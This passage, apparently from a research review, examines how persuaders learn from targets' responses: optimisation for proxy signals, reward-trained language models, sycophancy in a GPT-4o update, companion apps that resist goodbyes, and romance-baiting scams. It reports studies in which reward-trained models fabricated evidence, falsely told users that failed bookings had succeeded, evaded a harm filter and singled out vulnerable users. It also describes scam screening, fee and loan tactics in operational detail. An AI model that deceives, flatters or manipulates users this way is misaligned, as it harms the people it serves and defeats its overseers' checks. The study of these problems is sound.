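A persuader can gain only so much by running tests on one person. If people respond alike, other people's results predict her response well, but tailoring the message to her adds little. Tailoring could help more when people differ a lot, but then other people's results are a poorer guide, and he has to learn from her own few responses. The exception is when a visible trait predicts the difference, as party did in the ad experiment. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier work in which appeals to authority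 helped on average but backfired for up to 35% of people. If that is right, a persuader could learn a good deal about individuals, although chance results in a short record can also look like personal differences.

### Optimizing the wrong signal

Payments and votes are rare, so persuaders optimize for a more frequent proxy, such as clicks or replies. This lets them learn much faster, but the messages that get the most clicks or replies may not be the ones that bring in the most money or votes.

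Suppose a fraudster has two opening messages. The first gets replies from 60% of people and money from 2%, while the second gets replies from 40% and money from 3%. A bandit algorithm that counts replies would clearly favour the first message after a couple of hundred people, and he would earn a third less than he would with the second. He would need to try each message on about 3,820 people to learn from payments that the second is better.

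Replies can easily be a poor guide for choosing messages, because a message can attract them for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. An outrageous claim provokes arguments, and a confusing one gets questions. People who reply more may well also pay more, but replies are a good guide only if the messages that get more of them also bring in more money.

A message that does well on one measure of persuasion may not do well on another. The petition study found almost no correlation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. In the campaign archive, pushier ads did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but Hewitt and colleagues did not find the same consistent link with vote choice. They also warn that the ads with the largest immediate effects may not have the most lasting effects. Offer-Westort and colleagues found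 that fact-check labels had no detectable effect on intentions to share false posts, although many earlier experiments had found that fact checks reduce belief in them.

Other studies optimize or report measures even further from persuasion. The exercise studies used acceptance and perceived helpfulness. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that matching political ads to people's personalities would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, but it counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Meguellati and colleagues reported that people preferred LLM-written ads to human-written ones 59.1% of the time, which doesn't show that the ads would sell more.

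Choosing messages by an imperfect proxy can beat choosing at random, provided that messages that do better on the proxy usually also do better on the real goal. Hewitt and colleagues cite research by Daniel O'Keefe suggesting that the messages that persuade best in surveys usually also do best at changing behaviour. In data from several other studies, they also found that ads that did better in a first test tended to do better again six months later.

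Online sellers need proxies less than political campaigns do. David Rand, who worked on the microtargeting experiment, told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted. A fraudster is closer to the seller because he learns exactly who paid and how much, though this may take weeks.

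A fraudster with records of many past victims could check which early responses preceded a payment, such as a question about how withdrawals work, and count only those. They would then be a better guide to whether the next person will pay, but they may stop being reliable once he chooses messages to produce them. A message written to prompt questions about withdrawals will also get them from people who have no intention of investing.

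## Training language models on people's responses

A bandit algorithm can only choose among messages or types of message that someone has already defined. Training on people's responses changes what a model writes, and the change carries over to new people and new topics.

Developers can deliberately train a language model on people's responses to make it more persuasive. They can also make a model manipulative by accident, if they train it to earn users' approval and manipulation sometimes earns it. Experiments with real people show that training can make models more persuasive. The evidence that it can teach a model to single out susceptible people comes from simulations. Neither kind of experiment shows what the models in use today do to their users. Finding that out requires evidence from the products themselves.

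### Choosing replies with a reward model

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which an LLM had tried to change someone's political opinion. Given the conversation so far, the reward model predicts how much the person's opinion will move.

At each turn, the system scored at least 12 candidate replies from the persuader and showed the person only the highest-scoring one. The persuader's parameters stayed fixed, so anything the system had learned from earlier people's responses was in the scoring.

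The benefit depends on the candidates as well as the scoring. If the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve, then:

expected gain per reply = c × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. The factor c corresponds to the 1.54 in the formula for testing ten ads. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, the number the researchers used in a later experiment, so using 20 instead of 12 would raise the gain by only 15%. With invented values of 0.5 points for s and 0.4 for r, the gain from 12 candidates is 0.33 points per reply, or about 2.3 points over seven replies if the gains add up. The gain would be half as large if the candidates varied half as much.

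The reward model made two open-weight Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive (p < 0.001). The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial developers' models gained only 0.63 points on average (p = 0.003), with estimates of −0.08 points in the first of two experiments and 0.80 in the second. The researchers suggest that these more polished models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from and would mean a smaller s in the formula.

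They also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which was not significant (p = 0.23). One possible reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so the models imitated a lot of unremarkable text. The reward model avoids this problem when it ranks replies, because all the candidates are for the same person at the same point in the conversation.

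It is less clear what the reward model was selecting for. The Llama models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation when the reward model chose their replies. At the 0.30 points per claim that the researchers found across strategies, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

The reward model reads the whole conversation, so it could be choosing replies that suit the person, or equally ones that work on almost everyone. Giving it extra personal data made little difference, which slightly favours the second explanation. A direct test would be to hide the person's messages from the reward model and see how much of the gain remained.

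Training with other aims can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages of OpenAI's training. The details of those stages are not public, so we can't tell whether users' responses contributed.

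*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with real people, found a different pattern. The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Some of the texts came from three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers had trained the first on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive. They trained the second on persuasive arguments as well. The third also learned from pairs of arguments, one of which had changed readers' ratings more than the other.

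The second version changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the first (p = 0.006), but the third added only another 0.03 (p = 0.81). Only the third version's training included learning which arguments had worked better on people. So here imitation helped and feedback did not, the reverse of the earlier result.

The conflict may not be real. The test statistics imply that the last stage could have had an effect anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so a useful gain is still possible. The pairs used in that stage came from the same collection of arguments the model had already been trained on, so they may have contained little new information. Texts by GPT-4 also moved readers no more than neutral texts did, which is odd because similar models have done well in other experiments.

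### Practising on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so researchers usually train persuaders against another LLM that plays the listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this way. They rewarded it for moving the listener towards a claim, then measured how far it moved three different LLM listeners in three rounds of argument. The table gives the average movement on a seven-point scale.

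| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The persuader also improved against listeners not used in its training. But how far a listener moved depended far more on which listener it was than on the training. Before any training, the persuader moved Mistral more than six times as far as Llama. The size of a gain against one LLM is therefore a poor guide to how far a person would move. Cheng and You had 45 people check transcripts, and on the whole they found the Llama listener's reactions reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade those people.

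Other researchers have tried to train models to infer what the listener is thinking. In *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025), the persuader considers possible objections to its claim, and a separate module predicts how far the listener agrees with each one. This system, with 3 billion parameters, outperformed much larger models such as GPT-4o by a relative 39.4%. The listeners were again LLMs.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, made the listener harder to read. Each simulated listener had one of four hidden reasons for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pressured, and the persuader had to infer it from the replies. A final yes or no reveals little about which message helped. So after each turn, the researchers put three questions to a temporary copy of the listener, including whether it was now more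 open to the proposal. They read off the probabilities that it assigned to "yes" and "no". If B<sub>t</sub> is the average of P(yes) − P(no) after turn t, the reward for that turn is:

r<sub>t</sub> = (B<sub>t</sub> − B<sub>t−1</sub>)/2

For example, if B rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the persuader gets a reward of 0.3. The persuader never sees the listener's answers, which affect it only through training. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward.

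More detailed feedback clearly made the training more effective, but the researchers' simulation favored adapting, because a listener who hears the same tactic more than twice without progress becomes permanently resistant to it. Real people may tolerate repetition better. Developers also can't observe the probabilities in a person's head directly, although people can rate their own views after each message.

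Adaptive training doesn't always work, even when the target is an LLM. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained three models to choose among 11 psychological tactics for convincing an LLM of false facts, such as that a writer had worked in Paris rather than Munich. When the models could choose their own tactics, training raised the success rate by less than 2 percentage points for two of them and lowered it by 3.6 points for the third.

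The main reason to doubt such results is that LLM listeners don't change their minds as people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 talked to people who rated their agreement after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a good deal early on and then went part of the way back.

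Ordinary LLM listeners did not reproduce this pattern. When another LLM rated how human each listener seemed, real people scored 80 out of 100, an ordinary LLM listener about 65, and a listener that tracked several linked beliefs 81. The ordinary listener also shifted somewhat toward the position of a deliberately naive persuader, while the one with linked beliefs shifted slightly away from it. A model trained against ordinary LLM listeners may therefore learn arguments that would not persuade a person.

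Some of what models learn from simulated listeners also works on people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. They then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by a trained Llama model and one by the untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This advantage is modest but statistically significant, and the study measured it with single messages rather than conversations.

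Persuading real people would still not prove that a model had learned to read them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people by giving them information, apparently without working out what each person didn't know.

### Dishonesty as a by-product

A persuader rewarded for changing someone's mind gets the same reward whether it uses evidence or a lie. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies what models do under such a reward. An LLM prosecutor tried to persuade an LLM juror to convict in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything the prosecutor made up.

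They rewarded the prosecutor for raising the juror's probability of conviction over three rounds. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10%, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. The model's fabricated claims also increased, from about one per case to more than six. After training, it also fabricated more when it played a house seller or a nutritionist, although it had not trained on either task.

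Fabrication, which the researchers had never asked for, was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were too.

Some of this was not lying in the ordinary sense, because later versions of the models made more mistakes than earlier ones when the researchers asked them directly whether fabricated claims were true. Extra training to recognise fabrications brought accuracy close to 100% but hardly reduced the use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half, but persuasion then improved by only about a quarter, compared with 76% for the smaller model without penalties. This comparison is rough because the two runs used different instructions.

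El and Zou found smaller and less consistent increases in dishonesty. After one kind of training, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama and from 0.9% to 1.3% for Qwen. Disinformation in social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama but rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen, which the paper's abstract reports as a 188.6% increase. Training on an audience's choices often, but not always, makes models less honest.

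### Training for approval

A developer can produce manipulation without rewarding persuasion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the reward was a simulated user's thumbs-up. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. The model talked to simulated users, and an LLM judged how those users would rate its messages. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

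| User's situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells a therapy chatbot about a wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage it |
| Wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant first experience after trying it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user to try it |
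| Asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few training cycles and became more extreme with each further cycle. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

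In these first runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would resent being encouraged to relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and other users. Background descriptions implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

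An example shows why so few gameable users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 20% of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 78.8% approval, and giving everyone encouragement earns 11.6%. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice earns 80.2%.

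A model that can't tell users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, but one that can earns an extra 1.4 percentage points by targeting gameable users. This advantage shrinks as the share of gameable users falls, but the reward never discourages targeting. The advantage might become too small for training to pick up, though the researchers saw little sign of that when the share was below 2%.

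The therapy model wrote only one reply per conversation, so it couldn't test a user's reactions and must have recognised gameable users from their background and opening message. Within the conversation, that is personalization. The feedback came earlier, during training, when the model learned from simulated users' ratings which people to treat differently.

Training on longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the model noticeably more harmful. Methods have since improved, and Liu and colleagues trained their persuader on conversations of up to six turns. That is still far less than the weeks a romance scammer spends on one person.

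### Attempted fixes and the simulated users

Williams and colleagues tried two main ways to prevent the manipulation. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased, although the model did better on standard safety tests.

The second was to have another LLM remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that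 got through.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them gameable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, or whether a model could recognise those people. Real feedback is also patchier, since people can ignore the rating buttons. In one set-up, users try something harmful and then rate the chatbot more highly because they enjoyed it, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

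They reply that their conclusion needs only a small minority of gameable users. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on real people's ratings taught a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Both points are good reasons to think that training can exploit human mistakes, but they are weaker evidence for targeting, because a model usually has no information about the people paid to rate its answers and so can't tailor its answers to each of them. The targeting result still comes from simulated users.

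### The GPT-4o update

A real product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

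The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. That signal had helped keep the sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that evaluations without live users missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked it in A/B tests, and the company released it. OpenAI had used short-term approval to help train the model and then to help justify its release, but a test of whether users like a model is unlikely to detect sycophancy.

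This is good evidence that training on real users' reactions can change how a deployed model treats people. It doesn't confirm the more alarming simulated result, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one aimed at vulnerable users. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, which had made several changes at once. Retraining the same model without the thumbs-up reward would show how much it contributed.

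OpenAI announced that it would change its training and the model's standing instructions to discourage sycophancy, and add guardrails to make the model more honest. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company as saying that it had underestimated how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use would become a bigger part of its safety work.

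Later research suggests the problem persists. Using posts from two Reddit forums, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context made LLMs' replies more sycophantic. Upset people may therefore get more agreement when they most need a second opinion. It is unclear from this finding whether training on users' ratings is the cause, since a model could also learn to comfort upset people from ordinary human writing.

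### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and their makers have an interest in keeping people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected chatbots' replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six apps. On five of the apps, an average of more than a third of the replies used an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. None of the replies on the sixth app, Flourish, did, so a companion app can evidently work without such appeals.

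The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 US adults. Emotional appeals made people up to 14 times more active after they had said goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The appeals also made them more likely to see the chatbot as manipulative and to say they would stop using the app. Measuring only the length of conversations would not reveal these reactions.

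Recognising sycophancy may not be enough to resist it. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to LLMs for emotional support, participants who could identify overt sycophancy said they still felt drawn to it.

The companion-app study shows that commercial chatbots use emotional pressure and that it affects what people do, but not that the chatbots learned it from users' responses. A company could have written it into the chatbot's instructions, or the model could have picked it up from romantic fiction. The tactic also requires almost no knowledge of the individual, because a simple rule can detect a goodbye and send everyone the same plea. To find out whether training was responsible, a company would have to compare its chatbot's replies before and after training on engagement, and check whether lonely users got more pleas than others.

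## How romance and investment scammers use victims' responses

Romance-baiting gangs mostly rely on people to apply the emotional pressure that companion apps automate. They make thousands of workers, many of them trafficked, chat with strangers for weeks or months from compounds across Southeast Asia. Because so many people are reading and answering messages, these scams look like the clearest real-world case of deceptive persuasion that adapts to its target.

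Recent research draws on evidence from both scammers and victims. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, analysed 26 training manuals for scammers from public Telegram channels. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims, most of them men and about half of them in the United States.

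The manuals describe what managers want scammers to do, which may differ from what scammers actually do. Victims can describe only what they noticed. None of these studies followed people who heard from scammers but never paid.

### Contact and screening

Many of these scams begin with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, and others with a match on a dating app or a comment on social media. This first approach is largely open-loop. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write comments under people's posts. The group typically targeted men who seemed to be over 40, often in medical jobs, and frequently replied to posts about golf. This personalization relied on public information and required no response from the target.

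Scammers start learning from a victim's responses with the first reply. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, after which the scam team decided whether to continue. Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole scam list the same five facts to collect: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. Workers also drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or never warm to the scammer.

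At this point, the replies affect who gets more of the scammer's time much more than they affect what he says.

### Trust-building

For the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed, the trust-building stage lasted 3 to 11 months. Scammers wrote every day and used what victims said in one conversation to shape later ones.

Scammers adapt their invented identity to the target. According to one manual, the character can be unmarried, divorced or widowed, and can have children, depending on the target's age and situation. If the target does not respond to romance, some manuals recommend talking about family life and taking an interest in the target's children instead.

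Scammers also use mirroring: they agree with the victim and react warmly to whatever the victim says. One victim recalled a scammer who agreed with them on "almost everything, from politics to lifestyle choices". In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, chatbots that drifted towards people's opinions barely changed those opinions. Scammers don't have this problem, because they aren't trying to change anyone's politics and can give way on everything except money.

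Personal details become more useful to the scammer once the conversation turns to investing. Six of the 26 victims said the scammer had tailored the investment pitch to their circumstances. One had mentioned student loans, and the scammer claimed to have paid off similar debts with these investments. The manuals also tell scammers to adopt the victim's dreams and make them more expensive, for example by talking a man who hopes to buy a Honda into wanting a Mercedes or a Porsche, so that he has a reason to invest more.

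The interviews don't show how much such knowledge helps the scammer. The other 20 victims did not report this kind of tailoring, and they also paid.

Long grooming is older than cryptocurrency scams. Monica Whitty's 2013 model of romance fraud already placed it between the first contact through an attractive profile and the request for money, which she called the sting. Citing her work, Asyalı and colleagues report that scammers often test the victim at the end of the trust-building stage. The scammer asks for something small, such as a gift, and moves on to the investment if the victim agrees. The gift is useful mainly as a sign of whether the victim will comply, which the scammer can learn before making a large request that might give him away.

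Oak and Shafiq note that traditional romance scammers ask for money fairly quickly, often by inventing a personal emergency. In romance-baiting, the scammer instead claims to be helping the victim get rich. The victim doesn't have to feel generous, and the first payment can be tiny.

### Small payouts, handover and invented fees

The 26 victims first invested between $20 and $125. On the fake trading platforms, all of them saw this money grow two to five times. Three said they were able to withdraw some of it. One put in $25, watched it become $100 and took the money out as a gift card.

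A payout like this costs the scammer money, as the early repayments did in the trust game, but it eases the victim's most sensible doubt, whether the platform pays. Real payouts don't seem essential, though, since most of the 26 victims reported no withdrawal at this stage and all of them went on to invest much more.

When a valuable target seems ready to invest, junior workers hand the conversation over to senior staff. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff contacted targets and built trust. The other 13% were managers, who extracted the money and handled strategy, money laundering and the technical systems. Other gangs may divide the work differently, but insiders consistently described the handover.

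They explained that extraction requires improvisation, careful reading of emotions and quick responses to resistance. This is good evidence that the gangs think responsiveness is valuable. The gangs could also have other reasons for the handover. A mistake at this stage wastes weeks of work, and a gang boss may not want trafficked workers to have access to the money.

Victims described several ways that scammers responded to reluctance. One victim, who had only $500 in the account, hesitated over an investment with a $1,000 minimum. The scammer offered to lend the rest, and the money then appeared on the fake platform at no cost to the scammer. Another victim's supposed partner became angry and asked whether the victim was serious about settling down. Nine victims said that the scammer suggested paying with credit cards.

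Eventually, the victim refuses to invest more and tries to withdraw the money. The scammer can then infer that new deposits are ending, and he delays or demands a final payment. Ten victims saw error messages or a notice that their account was under review. For 16, the platform demanded fees or taxes before it would release anything. One victim with an apparent balance of $250,000 had to pay $75,000, or 30%, in tax. The victim asked the platform to deduct this from the balance, but it refused, claiming that government rules required a direct payment.

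Only 4 of the 16 paid, even after months of trust-building. But even a low success rate is worthwhile for the scammer at this point, because he has little left to lose.

All but one of the 26 victims said the scammer then broke off contact. But fifteen victims later paid between $120 and $1,700 to people posing as police or other officials, sometimes with a story about recovering the lost money. The same gang may have been responsible in some of these cases, or other criminals may have learned who had already paid. Either way, the earlier payment showed the criminals who might pay again.

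### How much of this a script could do

Closed-loop persuasion doesn't require much understanding of the victim. A scammer needs only a fixed script with a few branches to demand a tax from everyone who tries to withdraw money. The table gives a rough judgement of how far simple rules could replace a person reading the victim's responses.

| What the scammer observes | What changes | Could a simple rule do it? |
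| --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth, frequency of replies, persistent doubts | Whether he continues | Mostly |
| Age and marital status | The character's history | Yes |
| Opinions, debts and hopes | What he agrees with and how he presents the investment | Partly, but he must remember details and write fluently |
| Reluctance to invest more | Whether he offers a loan, reassures or shows anger | Probably not well |
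| An attempt to withdraw | Whether he invents a fee or a delay | Yes |

The gangs rely heavily on scripts. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers simply copied and pasted prepared dialogue, although they also received training in manipulation. The gangs can put inexperienced workers to work quickly because their manuals contain suitable stories, compliments and answers to objections.

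Some choices that look personal are the same for every target. One worker played a successful woman in the beauty industry. The gang chose that job because most men wouldn't ask detailed questions about it, and because it made the character seem rich enough not to need their money. The worker can use this character without noticing anything about the man she is talking to, because it relies on how men in general tend to respond.

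A manual can therefore record what scammers learned from earlier victims. Gressel and colleagues report that senior staff refine the scripts, which would be a slow feedback loop across many people. However, Asyalı and colleagues found no signs of systematic updates or revised versions in the manuals they collected. Gangs may keep their revisions private, or they may learn less from their results than a company running A/B tests. It is impossible to tell without records of which scripts they tried and how much each one earned.

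### What scammers used language models for

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. In all 34 of these interviews, the insider reported using ChatGPT in daily work. Scammers routinely used it to translate messages, polish their tone, and draft replies from pasted chat history.

When a model only translates, the worker still decides what to say, and the main benefit is access to victims who speak other languages. A model that drafts replies from the chat history also determines how to respond to what the victim says, so it takes over part of the feedback loop even if a worker checks and sends each reply.

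OpenAI saw a similar pattern in accounts it banned. The group behind them mainly translated chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Sometimes it asked for a reply in a particular voice, such as a flirty young woman's, and supplied the invented person's education, job and hobbies. Many of its attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some public comments got no response. Other chats mentioned transfers worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone made them.

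The interviews and the banned accounts are independent evidence, and both indicate that humans were still running the conversations. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described early experiments with more ambitious uses, such as generating many versions of the opening message or having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard reports of automated first contact, but none of a model running the whole trust-building stage or the whole scam by itself.

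Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Gressel and colleagues argue that full automation is nevertheless inevitable, since prices are falling and software is harder to raid than a compound, though they expect humans to control the extraction stage for longer. Calling full automation inevitable is a strong claim, but their reasoning is plausible for the first two stages, which are mostly scripted text. In their seven-day trial, a model also won more trust than human operators did.

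The interviews ended in 2025, and practice may have changed since. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, warns that investment scammers often use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its recipient. This suggests that scammers are automating more than translation. But the report does not explain how much of each conversation the AI handles, or whether scammers still use it once someone has replied.

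The same report links AI to $632 million of investment fraud losses in 2025, about 7% of the total, and to $19 million of losses from romance and similar confidence fraud, about 2%. These figures are almost certainly underestimates, because victims can't easily tell that a model translated or drafted a message, and the FBI says many don't realise how far AI may be involved. If daily use of ChatGPT is anywhere near as common as the 34 interviews suggest, most victims of romance-baiting have probably read some text from a language model.

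### What people report losing

According to the FBI, people filed 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and reported losing $7.2 billion. This type of fraud is the closest official category to romance-baiting, though it also includes cases without romance. Reported losses to confidence and romance fraud were $929 million.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, puts reported losses to all fraud at $15.9 billion in 2025, including $7.9 billion from investment scams (*The Rising Scam Economy*, 2026). Its database combines reports from many organisations, including complaints made to the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

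True losses are probably much higher than reported. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for under-reporting, the agency's upper estimate of consumers' fraud losses in 2024 was $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. The estimate depends heavily on the agency's assumptions about victims who don't report.

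Some victims say nothing because they are ashamed, as several told Oak and Shafiq. Others don't yet know they have anything to report. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud through a programme that tries to reach people before they lose more, and 78% had not realised it was a scam. This percentage probably doesn't apply to victims in general, because everyone eventually has trouble withdrawing the money, but it does show that victims can go a long time without noticing the deception.

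Complaints can also overstate particular losses. The FBI warns that the $1.4 billion it attributes to recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get stolen money back, may include money victims lost in the original fraud.

Rising totals do not show that scammers have become more persuasive, either. Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 25% in 2025, but the number of complaints rose by 48%. The average loss per complaint therefore fell by about 16%, to roughly $117,000. Gangs may have contacted more people, or victims may have become more willing to report smaller losses.

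### Why success does not measure the gain from feedback

Loss figures don't show how much the same targets would have paid a scammer who followed the best fixed plan. A gang could steal billions because it adapts well, because it contacts millions of people, or because its standard story is very good.

Interviews with victims have a related problem. Everyone Oak and Shafiq interviewed had fallen for the scam, so a tactic that all of them experienced may be no more effective than one that none of them did. Scammers may also have mirrored the opinions of thousands of people who stopped replying after a week. A gang's complete chat records, including conversations with people who never paid, would show how often each tactic preceded a payment. They still wouldn't show whether the tactic caused the payment, because scammers choose tactics to suit the target and may put the most effort into people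 who already seem likely to pay.

Screening makes success even harder to interpret. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that some fraudsters benefit from putting sceptics off. He wanted to explain why so many scam emails offered a share of a fortune in Nigeria when this story was already notorious. Sending emails costs almost nothing, he reasoned, but answering the replies takes work. A far-fetched email attracts fewer replies than a believable one, but the people who do reply are much more likely to pay rather than become suspicious partway through.

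Suppose a fraudster can send either kind of email to the same number of addresses, and each victim eventually pays $2,000. These figures are invented:

| | Believable email | Far-fetched email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reply | 2,000 | 150 |
| People who eventually pay | 50 | 30 |
| Share of conversations that succeed | 2.5% | 20% |
| Total payments | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $60 | −$20,000 | $51,000 |
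| Profit if each conversation costs $5 | $90,000 | $59,250 |

If a conversation costs $60, the fraudster should send the far-fetched email. His success rate is then eight times higher, even though he defrauds 20 fewer people and is no better at persuading them. The rate rises because the email removes most of the people who would have said no, but someone who saw only the 20% success rate might credit his skill at reading victims.

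Romance-baiting gangs have to do more of the filtering themselves, because a friendly text to a supposedly wrong number is not far-fetched in this way. Their workers spend a few conversations finding out who has money and seems receptive, and drop the rest. The effect on the success rate is similar. The filtering also makes the senior staff look more persuasive, because they meet only the people who have passed every earlier test. They might extract money from most of these people even if they were no more persuasive than the junior workers.

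Cheap language models could reverse the incentive to put sceptics off. In the example, the believable email becomes more profitable once a conversation costs less than about $22. If a model could hold each conversation for $5 and persuade people just as well, the fraudster would earn more by having it talk to all 2,000 people who reply to that email. He would find 50 victims instead of 30, even though his success rate would fall from 20% to 2.5%.

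## Language models that deceive the people they persuade

That calculation assumes that a language model can win people's trust as well as a human scammer can. Gressel and colleagues tested this by having volunteers text two strangers for a week without telling them that one was an LLM.

The researchers recruited 36 people, mostly through a university. Four took part in a pilot, and 10 of the other 32 withdrew, which left 22. The volunteers thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online, and agreed to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners had similar invented life stories and a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic.

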